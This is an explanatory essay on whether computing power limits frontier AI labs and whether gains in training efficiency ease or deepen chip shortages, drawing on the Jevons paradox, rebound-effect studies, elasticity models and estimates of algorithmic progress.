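# Is compute the binding constraint on frontier AI, and do efficiency gains ease or worsen the shortage?

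## What compute is, and what would make it a binding constraint

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). It comes from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, needs compute both when its developer trains it on text and other data and each time someone asks it a question. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others.

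In the spring of 2026, investors and developers began to talk of a "compute crunch", in which demand for AI grows faster than companies can build and power data centres (Scientific American, *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*). Yet the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, by a factor of about three a year according to an estimate Epoch AI used in an early 2025 essay. Savings on that scale could end a shortage, or make it worse if they lead labs to attempt more training.

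The disagreement reached the stock market in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had released a model that matched Meta's Llama 3 405B using about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 per cent, which cut its market value by $589 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. It was the largest one-day loss for any American company, and Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which sell or run data-centre equipment, each fell by at least 8.7 per cent, NBC DFW reported. The same day Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient (Fortune, 2025). In the Jevons paradox, more efficient use of a resource increases demand so much that total consumption rises.

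The investors who sold Nvidia shares and Nadella both accepted that DeepSeek had been efficient, but they disagreed about what buyers would do next. The sellers expected a lab that could build an equally good model with a tenth of the chips to buy fewer chips. Nadella expected cheaper AI to find more users and more uses, so that the spare chips would be used too. The fall in Nvidia's shares doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is only evidence of what investors expected about Nvidia's profits on one Monday. Later growth in spending doesn't settle it either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) pointed out that total spending was still climbing while the cost of compute fell, and called this a classic Jevons paradox. But the paradox requires that efficiency itself caused the rise, and spending may have climbed because the products got better or because investors had money to place. To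 tell whether efficiency was the cause, one would have to know how much compute labs would have bought without the savings.

### Units and scale

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed that training GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with that much 8-bit speed, so researchers can use it to add up chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

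A formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turns operations into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 30 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, whose peak 16-bit speed is 989 trillion operations a second, needs about 94 million chip-hours, or 43,000 chips for ninety days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs roughly $190 million.

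The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it is based on 8-bit speed, while running a model also depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Judging a shortage of serving capacity by counts of H100-equivalents therefore understates how fast supply has grown.

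Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which some 16 million were probably running. The new capacity sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

### Three quantities under one name

A lab's chips do three kinds of work. Labs run experiments to try out ideas, mostly at small scale. A final training run produces a model that the lab releases. Inference is running a trained model, mostly for customers, though labs also run models internally to generate training data and to test them. Much of the confusion about whether AI "needs less compute" comes from mixing up the following sums.

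Compute per final run is the smallest of the three measures, and it is what people usually mean by the cost of training a model. R&D compute adds the rest of development: experiments, failed runs, generated data, and models that are never released. Total compute also includes inference, the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Final training runs accounted for about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D spending. These figures are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with the last quarter projected, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. The proportions would be broadly similar even if the figures were off by a fair amount.

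A developer's total demand for compute can rise even when its final training runs use less. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development probably took more, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Other labs show the same gap. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 12.3 per cent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese labs that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Anthropic, a larger lab, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. On the assumptions above, that would pay for about fifty runs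 of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from trial and error, uses chips less efficiently, but even at 5 per cent utilisation the money would pay for eight or nine runs of that size.

To a large extent the same chips can do any of this work, so the uses compete for them. Demand for inference peaks when customers are awake, but training can run at any hour. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training to avoid the peak hours and reduce costs.

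### Training efficiency and effective compute

Training efficiency is the amount of capability developers get from each unit of training compute. It rises as they find better algorithms and data. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by training efficiency, measured relative to a base year.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and over the next year training efficiency triples. The lab could now reproduce its old model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and hand back two thirds of the chips. It could spend 10²⁵ FLOP again and get a better model, one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old methods. Or it could spend five times as much as before, which is the yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in frontier training runs since 2020. Physical compute is then 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and effective compute 15 × 10²⁵. The efficiency gain is identical in all these cases, and the lab's demand for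 chips falls by two thirds, stays put or quintuples. (The two factors are not equally solid, either: one can count operations, but has to infer efficiency by comparing models.)

Efficiency gains have an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, which lets the labs with the most compute build better models with what they have. Epoch AI argued in its essay on DeepSeek that the balance between the two effects depends on the kind of improvement. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, mainly widens access. An algorithm that still helps at the largest scales gives the leading labs a reason to train on more compute than they had planned.

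### When a limit binds

A constraint binds if relaxing it would raise output, so that whoever faces it would pay to have it relaxed. Economists express this through the shadow price: what one more unit of a scarce input is worth to its user, whatever the market charges. Let a lab have at most *K* chip-hours, and divide them between research, *r*, and service to customers, *s*. It earns a value *V*(*r*, *s*) and pays a price *p* for each hour it uses. Its problem is to

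maximise *V*(*r*, *s*) − *p*(*r* + *s*), subject to *r* + *s* ≤ *K*

and if it does both kinds of work, the best division satisfies

∂*V*/∂*r* = ∂*V*/∂*s* = *p* + *μ*

The left-hand terms are the value that one more hour of compute would add in each use. A sensible lab makes them equal, since otherwise it would gain by moving chips from one use to the other. The shadow price is *p* + *μ*, where *μ* is the premium the lab would pay over the market price *p* for another hour. If chips rent for $2 an hour and another hour would bring in $5, then *μ* is $3 and the supply of compute is binding. If *μ* is zero, the lab already has all the compute it wants at $2. Compute may still be its largest expense, and its executives may still complain about the price, but they are not short of supply at that price.

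The time horizon matters too. A lab cannot change *K* this quarter, but it largely chooses *K* over the two years or so that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes to build. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, described that choice to Scientific American as a gamble, because a company cannot forecast demand and will have spent huge sums on idle capacity if it overbuilds. Some of today's shortage may result from companies' earlier caution about building.

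No lab publishes its shadow price, so outsiders have to look for symptoms of a shortage, such as rationing. In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users were hitting their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at peak times. According to Heim, companies would rather limit use than raise prices, so that everybody gets some of the service. But he also gave a reason for limits that doesn't require a shortage. A subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month and uses the model ten times as much as another costs the company about ten times as much, so even a company with spare chips would have reason to cap heavy use. Limits on customers who pay per unit of use would be much better evidence of a shortage.

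Rising prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. Chips become more cost-effective each year, which ought to lower rental prices, but the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Buyers as a group evidently wanted more computing time than sellers could supply at the old price, though the increase doesn't show which buyers got less than they wanted.

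A lab giving up projects for lack of chips would also be evidence that compute is binding. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million developers a week. It may have been moving scarce chips to a better use, but it may also have closed Sora because the product was losing money. The closure is therefore weak evidence of a shortage unless we know that customers were willing to pay what the videos cost to make.

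The closest thing to a visible shadow price is perhaps what a lab will pay for compute in a hurry. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor from xAI, another frontier lab. The rent was up to $15 billion a year, possibly a large premium over the usual price. Anthropic evidently valued the chips at more than the rent and xAI valued its own use of them at less, so a shortage at one lab need not mean a shortage at all of them.

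Money, electricity and memory chips can also be bottlenecks, but they limit how much compute a lab can get, so a lab held back by one of them is still short of compute. The bottleneck determines what would relieve the shortage. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) took Anthropic as a test case and judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Data, researchers and customers are stronger alternatives to compute as the binding constraint, because a lack of them lowers the value of compute itself. A longer training run teaches a model little without good data, chips for experiments sit idle without people to think of experiments, and capacity to produce more answers has no value if customers do not want them.

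Several limits can bind at once, which makes them hard to test. Suppose a lab has exactly enough electricity for its chips. Adding only a chip or only a kilowatt would gain it nothing, but adding both would help a good deal. Someone who relaxed one limit at a time would conclude that neither was binding. When one input can partly replace another, as a large batch of experiments may replace some of a researcher's judgement, both can have a positive shadow price at once, so it makes little sense to ask which is *the* constraint.

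The binding constraint may also change over time. At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and social media recommendation systems. A lab with enough money can outbid other buyers for chips, even in a year when factories make no more than planned. Epoch AI calculated how long that could last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. Well before then, their growth would depend on how fast the world can make chips and power them, however much they could pay.

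## Economic theory: when efficiency raises the demand for compute

The paradox that Nadella invoked in January 2025 comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about British coal by the economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons rejected a comforting idea of his time, that better engines and furnaces would make up for the exhaustion of the mines. A good steam engine then got only about a sixth of the possible work out of its coal, so there was room for improvement, but he thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

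Jevons explained the mechanism with blast furnaces. An industry's coal use is the number of its works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If ironmasters learn to make iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron then falls, customers buy more, and the additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the old ones save. Jevons pointed to Scotland, where ironmakers had cut the coal used per ton of iron to less than a third while their total consumption rose tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Cheaper smelting may not explain all of that growth. A writer whom Jevons quoted on the iron trade credited the savings with only "some part" of it.

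Efficiency can also create new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run. As Jevons put it, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In less than a century, engineers raised the work done per bushel of coal ten- to fifteenfold, and steam engines spread through mines, mills and waterworks. Jevons expected further savings to bring in the steam plough, which was not yet clearly cheaper than horses.

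He exempted household coal, about a third of British consumption, from the rule because he thought most of what families saved would stay in the ground. He conceded that a single industry might end up using less coal, but argued that its progress would stimulate other industries, which would use more. That argument makes his claim hard to test, since growth almost anywhere can count as evidence for it.

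### What economists later found about energy

Economists measure the rebound effect as a share of the expected saving. If a new air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year but saves only nine because its owner uses it more, the rebound is 10 per cent. A Jevons paradox occurs when the rebound exceeds 100 per cent.

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, reviewed the evidence and found nothing close to that for households. When the price of petrol or electricity falls by 1 per cent, people in rich countries generally use 0.05 to 0.4 per cent more, which implies a direct rebound of 5 to 40 per cent. They did not expect the total rebound, including effects on the rest of the economy, to exceed 60 per cent in most cases.

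*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021), a later review of 33 studies, found larger rebounds and concluded that they may erode more than half of the expected savings. The average rebound was 58 per cent in the 21 studies that simulated whole economies in detail and 71 per cent in the 12 that used other methods, and a few estimates exceeded 100 per cent. However, the simulation results depend heavily on how easily firms can replace other inputs with energy, which researchers dispute. Gillingham and colleagues had already warned that such models can produce nearly any outcome, because some assumptions make a Jevons paradox possible by construction and others rule out any rebound. The household estimates are more reliable, but they leave out the growth of new industries, on which Jevons's argument relied.

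The rebound also depends on the size of the market. Two of the simulations that Brockway and colleagues reviewed gave every industry a 5 per cent gain in energy efficiency. The rebound was about 30 per cent in the United Kingdom as a whole but over 100 per cent in Scotland, largely because Scotland sells so much electricity to England and Wales. Similarly, if only one AI lab becomes more efficient, it can take customers from its rivals, so its own demand for chips may rise even if the industry's demand falls.

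Changes in quality also make it harder to isolate the effect of efficiency on demand. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that helped households replace old air conditioners with efficient ones, after which the households used more electricity. People may have run the new machines more because they were better, for example quieter. The same problem arises with AI, because cheaper models often arrive along with better ones.

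We can't infer the size of the rebound for compute from any of this. Epoch AI noted in its essay on DeepSeek that greater efficiency has often increased total water consumption, while better fuel economy in vehicles has mostly reduced costs.

### The condition for a Jevons paradox

Suppose that an hour on a chip costs *p* and yields *A* units of AI work, where *A* is efficiency in training or in inference. A unit of work then costs *p*/*A*. If the price elasticity of demand for this work is *e*, buyers want

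*E* = *k* × (*p*/*A*)^(−*e*)

units of it. The factor *k* covers everything else that affects demand, such as incomes and the quality of the products. Since each chip-hour yields *A* units, the number of chip-hours that buyers need is

*C* = *E*/*A* = *k* × *p*^(−*e*) × *A*^(*e* − 1)

If efficiency rises by a factor of *A*, each unit of work needs 1/*A* as many chips. The work also becomes cheaper, so buyers want *A*^*e* times as much of it, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. Demand for chips is therefore multiplied by *A*^(*e* − 1), so it rises only if *e* is above 1 and falls if *e* is below 1.

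So far the price of chips has stayed the same, as it would if factories could supply any number at that price. Over a few months the opposite assumption is more realistic. If the supply stays at *K* chip-hours, the price has to move until buyers want exactly *K*. Setting *C* equal to *K* and solving for the price gives

*p* = (*k*/*K*)^(1/*e*) × *A*^((*e* − 1)/*e*)

Here is what happens when efficiency triples, with each result as a multiple of its earlier level:

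| Elasticity *e* | Chips demanded, if their price stays the same | Price of a chip-hour, if supply stays the same | Price of a unit of AI work, if supply stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.44 | 0.48 |

This gives an exact meaning to the claim that efficiency "intensifies scarcity": with the supply of chips unchanged, a gain in efficiency raises the value of one more chip. At an elasticity of 1.5, the price of a chip-hour rises by 44 per cent. If sellers hold the old price and ration chips, buyers want 73 per cent more chips than there are, and the shadow price rises instead of the price buyers pay. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain relieves the shortage, and the price of a chip-hour falls by two thirds.

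AI can still get cheaper when chips become scarcer. In the bottom row, a chip-hour costs 44 per cent more but does three times the work, so a given task costs about half as much. Labs may therefore face a worsening shortage while customers see prices fall.

In the longer run, supply responds. If chipmakers produce 1 per cent more for each 1 per cent rise in price, an elasticity of 1.5 raises both the number of chips and their price by about 25 per cent. The more slowly the industry builds factories and data centres, the more the extra demand raises prices rather than output.

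Ordinary growth in demand can easily be mistaken for a Jevons paradox, because chip purchases can rise along with efficiency even when efficiency gains reduce the number of chips buyers want. Suppose that *e* is 0.5 and efficiency triples, while better products and eager investors quadruple *k*. At an unchanged price, buyers want 2.3 times as many chips as before. Without the efficiency gain they would have wanted four times as many, so the gain reduced demand.

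### What makes demand elastic

A buyer will add compute until one more unit of AI work is worth no more than it costs. The elasticity of demand therefore depends on how the value of the work grows as the amount increases.

If doubling the work always raises its total value to a lab by 26 per cent, value grows as the cube root of *E*, and one more unit is worth an amount proportional to *E*^(−2/3). The lab buys work until this amount equals the unit cost *p*/*A*, so *E* is proportional to (*A*/*p*)^(3/2) and the elasticity is 1.5. If value instead approaches a ceiling, and each doubling of the work halves the remaining gap, one more unit is worth an amount proportional to *E*^(−2). *E* is then proportional to (*A*/*p*)^(1/2), and the elasticity is 0.5. In the borderline case, value grows logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same number of dollars. The elasticity is then 1, and greater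 efficiency does not change the demand for chips.

Efficiency raises the demand for chips only if the value of compute grows faster than a logarithm, so it is not enough that more compute always helps. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) overlook this in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. They argue that demand from models that reason in steps has no natural saturation point, so developers would probably reinvest even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency. But they also describe performance as improving with exponential investments of compute, which suggests that each further step in performance requires multiplying the compute. If every step is worth the same, value grows logarithmically and efficiency does not increase the demand for chips. Their conclusion requires each step to be worth more than the last. That may well be true, since a model that can finish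 a job alone could be worth far more than one that gets nine tenths of the way, but it depends on what customers will pay for, not on how models scale.

Compute is also only one of the costs of an AI service. Say chips account for half of the price, and demand for the service has an elasticity of 1.5. Tripling efficiency lowers the price by a third, and customers buy 84 per cent more. But each unit now needs a third of the chips, so demand for chips falls by 39 per cent even though demand for the service is elastic. For small efficiency gains, demand for chips rises only if the elasticity of demand for the service, multiplied by compute's share of its price, exceeds 1. Many buyers of AI may therefore care little about the price of compute, unlike a lab that spends most of its budget on chips.

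### Better models and wider access

Efficiency also affects developers differently according to their size. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of what its developer spends on training compute. Better chips and algorithms shift the whole curve, so a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The cost of a given level can fall quickly. They cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

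In the paper's main example, no developer can reach a new capability at first. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches it, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the large investor has moved on to more advanced capabilities, so the access effect spreads older ones without removing the leader's advantage.

The example holds everyone's budget constant, so it cannot by itself show whether efficiency raises total spending. Wider access can raise spending by bringing in developers who previously bought no compute, and higher performance can raise it by giving the leaders something new to sell. But wider access also lets anyone content with last year's capability get it with fewer chips.

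Pilz and colleagues discuss several conditions that affect whether efficiency gains raise demand for compute. Sometimes a small increase in training compute makes a model much more useful. Language models had to produce coherent sentences before anybody could build a chatbot on them, just as Savery's engine had to burn less coal before mine owners would want it. When efficiency first lets models cross such a threshold, only the largest investors can take advantage of it, and they have a strong reason to spend. Performance ceilings weaken that reason. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further efficiency was worth little to the leaders, while smaller developers could catch up.

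In competitive settings such as trading or lawsuits, the gain comes from beating an opponent, and Pilz and colleagues expect even a slight advantage to bring large rewards. Each firm therefore has good reason to buy more compute than its rivals. But a general rise in efficiency won't necessarily make them all buy more. If every trader's software becomes three times as efficient, their relative positions don't change, and their demand for chips may not either. A gain that one lab keeps secret is more disruptive, and Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their efficiency gains.

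### Epoch AI's argument that spending will rise

Epoch AI's essay goes further and predicts that better algorithms will raise spending on AI compute, both in dollars and as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when their relative prices change. If this elasticity is above 1, AI is a "gross substitute" for other goods, meaning that when AI gets cheaper, buyers shift towards it enough that its share of their spending rises. If the elasticity is below 1, AI is a "gross complement" and its share falls as it gets cheaper.

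For a small sector this amounts to the same test as before. In the standard model, where the elasticity of substitution is a constant *σ* and the sector takes a share *w* of all spending, the price elasticity is

*e* = *σ*(1 − *w*) + *w*

With *w* below 1 per cent, *e* and *σ* are almost equal, but the gap widens as AI's share of spending grows. If *σ* is 2 and AI takes 60 per cent of spending, *e* falls to 1.4. The rebound therefore weakens as AI spreads through the economy, but it still exceeds 100 per cent.

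Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect a high value. The first is the performance effect. Models keep improving predictably as developers add compute, and DeepSeek's main innovations should work at larger scales than DeepSeek used. The second is that AI can take over work that people do. If it could replace human labour in every task, businesses would have reason to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages and other pay make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6 per cent when the essay appeared. Compute's share of the economy could therefore rise a hundredfold.

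As evidence, the essay notes that spending on AI compute has recently risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms made training much cheaper. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces investment, but it doesn't measure *e*, because *k* was growing too. Gillingham and colleagues make the same objection about energy, where efficiency and total use both rose over the last century.

The essay's own counterexample is more informative. Falling chip prices affect spending in the same way as better algorithms. If the price of computation falls by a factor of *A*, spending on it changes by a factor of *A*^(*e* − 1), so the long history of cheaper hardware is some guide to *e*. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of American GDP rose from a negligible level in 1959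 to about 1 per cent in 2000, as one would expect if *e* were above 1. After the dot-com crash the share fell, reaching 0.6 per cent in early 2025, although computation kept getting cheaper.

Epoch AI concludes that general computing began as a gross substitute and became a gross complement. The historical record doesn't quite prove this, because some of the investment in 2000 was probably a bubble and new products drove much of the earlier growth. Still, it is a serious warning against extrapolating from past trends. In 1999, forty years of data suggested that cheaper computing raises computing's share of the economy, but that pattern did not hold over the next twenty-five years.

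### The case for a saturated market

One explanation for the reversal is that people had bought most of the computers they could use. Epoch AI compares them to mobile phones: a second phone adds little, because its owner can use only one at a time. Data centres went through something similar. Between 2010 and 2018 the computation they performed grew by 550 per cent while their electricity use grew by about 6 per cent, according to figures that Wiesner and colleagues cite. The electricity needed per computation had fallen by more than four fifths, and operators did not respond by using much more electricity in total. (Electricity is only part of the cost of computing, so this is weaker evidence about the demand for chips.)

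Estimates for rented cloud computing point the same way. Hull and Sattath (2026) collected them in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a study of cryptocurrency mining. They derive a similar condition, that subsidising useful computation raises electricity use if demand for it is elastic enough. An estimate for 2013 put the price elasticity of cloud demand at 1.2. More recent studies found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for various groups of virtual machines, and about 0.5 in another setting. A maturing market would produce such a decline, but the studies covered different customers and contracts, and none measured demand for compute in general.

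The same thing could happen to AI even if the technology keeps improving, if most of the tasks people pay for reach a point where a better model adds little. A content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a better model, and someone who wants a letter corrected doesn't need one that can do research mathematics. Once a cheap model does such tasks well, further efficiency gains mainly reduce the number of chips they require. Customers would then move to smaller models, and the leading labs would have fewer buyers for their next expensive one. Competitors with less compute would catch up, making the largest training runs harder to fund.

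The present boom does not count against this view either. A new technology needs a lot of equipment while it is spreading, and spending on computers grew faster than the economy for decades before it stopped doing so. Even if labs are desperately short of chips today, later efficiency gains could still leave them with too many.

The best reply is that a person can use only one phone at a time, but a company could run thousands of AI workers at once without a human supervising each one. Epoch AI accepts that this depends on how AI develops. It would expect total spending on compute to decline as the market filled up if progress stalled at roughly the level of early-2025 chatbots.

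Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, object to forecasts of a plateau on different grounds. They argue that nobody can infer total use from a saving per task without showing what happened to the savings. As models become cheaper to run, companies put them into search engines and office software, so training can fall while inference rises sharply. It is fair to ask for this evidence from anyone who forecasts either a plateau or a Jevons paradox.

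### Why theory cannot supply the elasticity

Economists can work out what follows from a given elasticity, but they need data to estimate its value. Without data, careful modellers have put it on opposite sides of 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) treats demand for AI inference as probably elastic, because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a forecast of AI's power needs, assumes an elasticity of only 0.2 to 0.7, because compute and electricity make up a small part of the value of AI services. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities for language models. Its preliminary values are just above 1, so a small error could reverse the conclusion. These elasticities are for the finished service,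 and the figure for chips would be lower if other costs make up much of the price.

The elasticity of demand for compute may differ by use. A lab that can train its next model with fewer chips might keep the final run the same size and use the spare chips for experiments, so the elasticity could be well below 1 for final training runs and above 1 for R&D. The elasticity for inference depends on customers rather than researchers.

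Gillingham and colleagues think energy demand is probably more elastic in the long run, because people need time to change their cars or move house. Companies likewise need time to build products around cheaper AI. If *e* is below 1 for the first few months after an efficiency gain and above 1 after a few years, the gain will ease the shortage of chips at first and worsen it later.

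## Measurements of how fast training efficiency improves

Elasticity determines whether an efficiency gain raises or lowers demand for chips, but the size of the change also depends on the size of the gain. A twentyfold gain would multiply demand by 4.5 at an elasticity of 1.5 and cut it by 78 per cent at 0.5, and both changes are far larger than a threefold gain would cause. Published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from almost nothing to far above twentyfold, so the methods behind them matter.

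Researchers measure gains in training efficiency in two main ways. In a statistical study, they collect models that others have trained, record each one's date, training compute and performance, and attribute to better methods whatever improvement the compute doesn't explain. In a controlled experiment, they train the models themselves, remove or swap one technique at a time, and measure how much compute each version needs to reach the same performance. Experiments are much better at isolating causes, but nobody outside the labs can afford to run them on frontier-size models.

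Measured gains in training efficiency can depend heavily on the choice of performance target. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objected that a different target would have given a different figure. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to add little. But old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to new methods.

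### Fitting trends to published models

The usual starting point for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It related each model's performance to its size, its date and the amount of text it was trained on. It considered only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose a little under threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools this estimate with three others, gives the 2024 estimate a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year. Over the whole period, the central rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold.

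The study falsely assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and understates efficiency. It overstates efficiency if developers with fewer chips compensate with better methods. Researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

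Ho's next study took in newer models and a wider range of abilities. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore stitched 38 of them together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(*a* × (*Q* − *D*))

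where *Q* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50 per cent. Since many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place all of them on one scale, including pairs that never took the same test.

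The second step relates capability to training compute *F*:

*Q* = *g* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *g* is the capability gained from additional compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*g*). The study's averages are 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *g*, so the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

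To estimate *g*, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but used the same methods and data. They had enough information on only three families of four models each, all from Meta, and the answer depends heavily on which family one uses:

| Model family | *g* | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
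| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low *g* means compute contributes little, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. The sixfold estimate is therefore based on twelve models, and its range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. The calculation also assumes that better methods save the same fraction of compute at every scale, which the researchers say they lacked the data to test.

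### Catching up with a capability and reaching a new one

Aaron Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured efficiency gains more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He chose a series of capability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he found that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and almost 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data.

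These are estimates of catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Progress at the frontier is how much further the leading labs can get with the same compute, which is harder to define because no model has reached those capabilities yet. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of an older one called BERT, shows how much the two can differ. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with 3 per cent of the compute, according to figures that Epoch AI quotes. The compute needed to nearly match BERT had fallen more than thirtyfold, but the technique required BERT to exist first and could not have produced a better model. Training both models took 103 per cent of BERT's compute, slightly more than training BERT alone.

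Followers also learn from a leader's success that a thing can be done, and often roughly how. This helps explain why catch-up rates are higher, but it doesn't readily explain a sixtyfold rate. Scher fits each line to at most eight models, and the slopes vary widely. At one capability level, the compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that level first with a huge training run and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher accepts that methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

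A critic on LessWrong, the forum where Scher published the analysis, suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results, since many people believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections remain. Developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models do much of their reasoning when they answer, which uses compute that the analysis leaves out. The data also lack some early proprietary models that may have reached a capability level with less compute than the first model on Scher's line.

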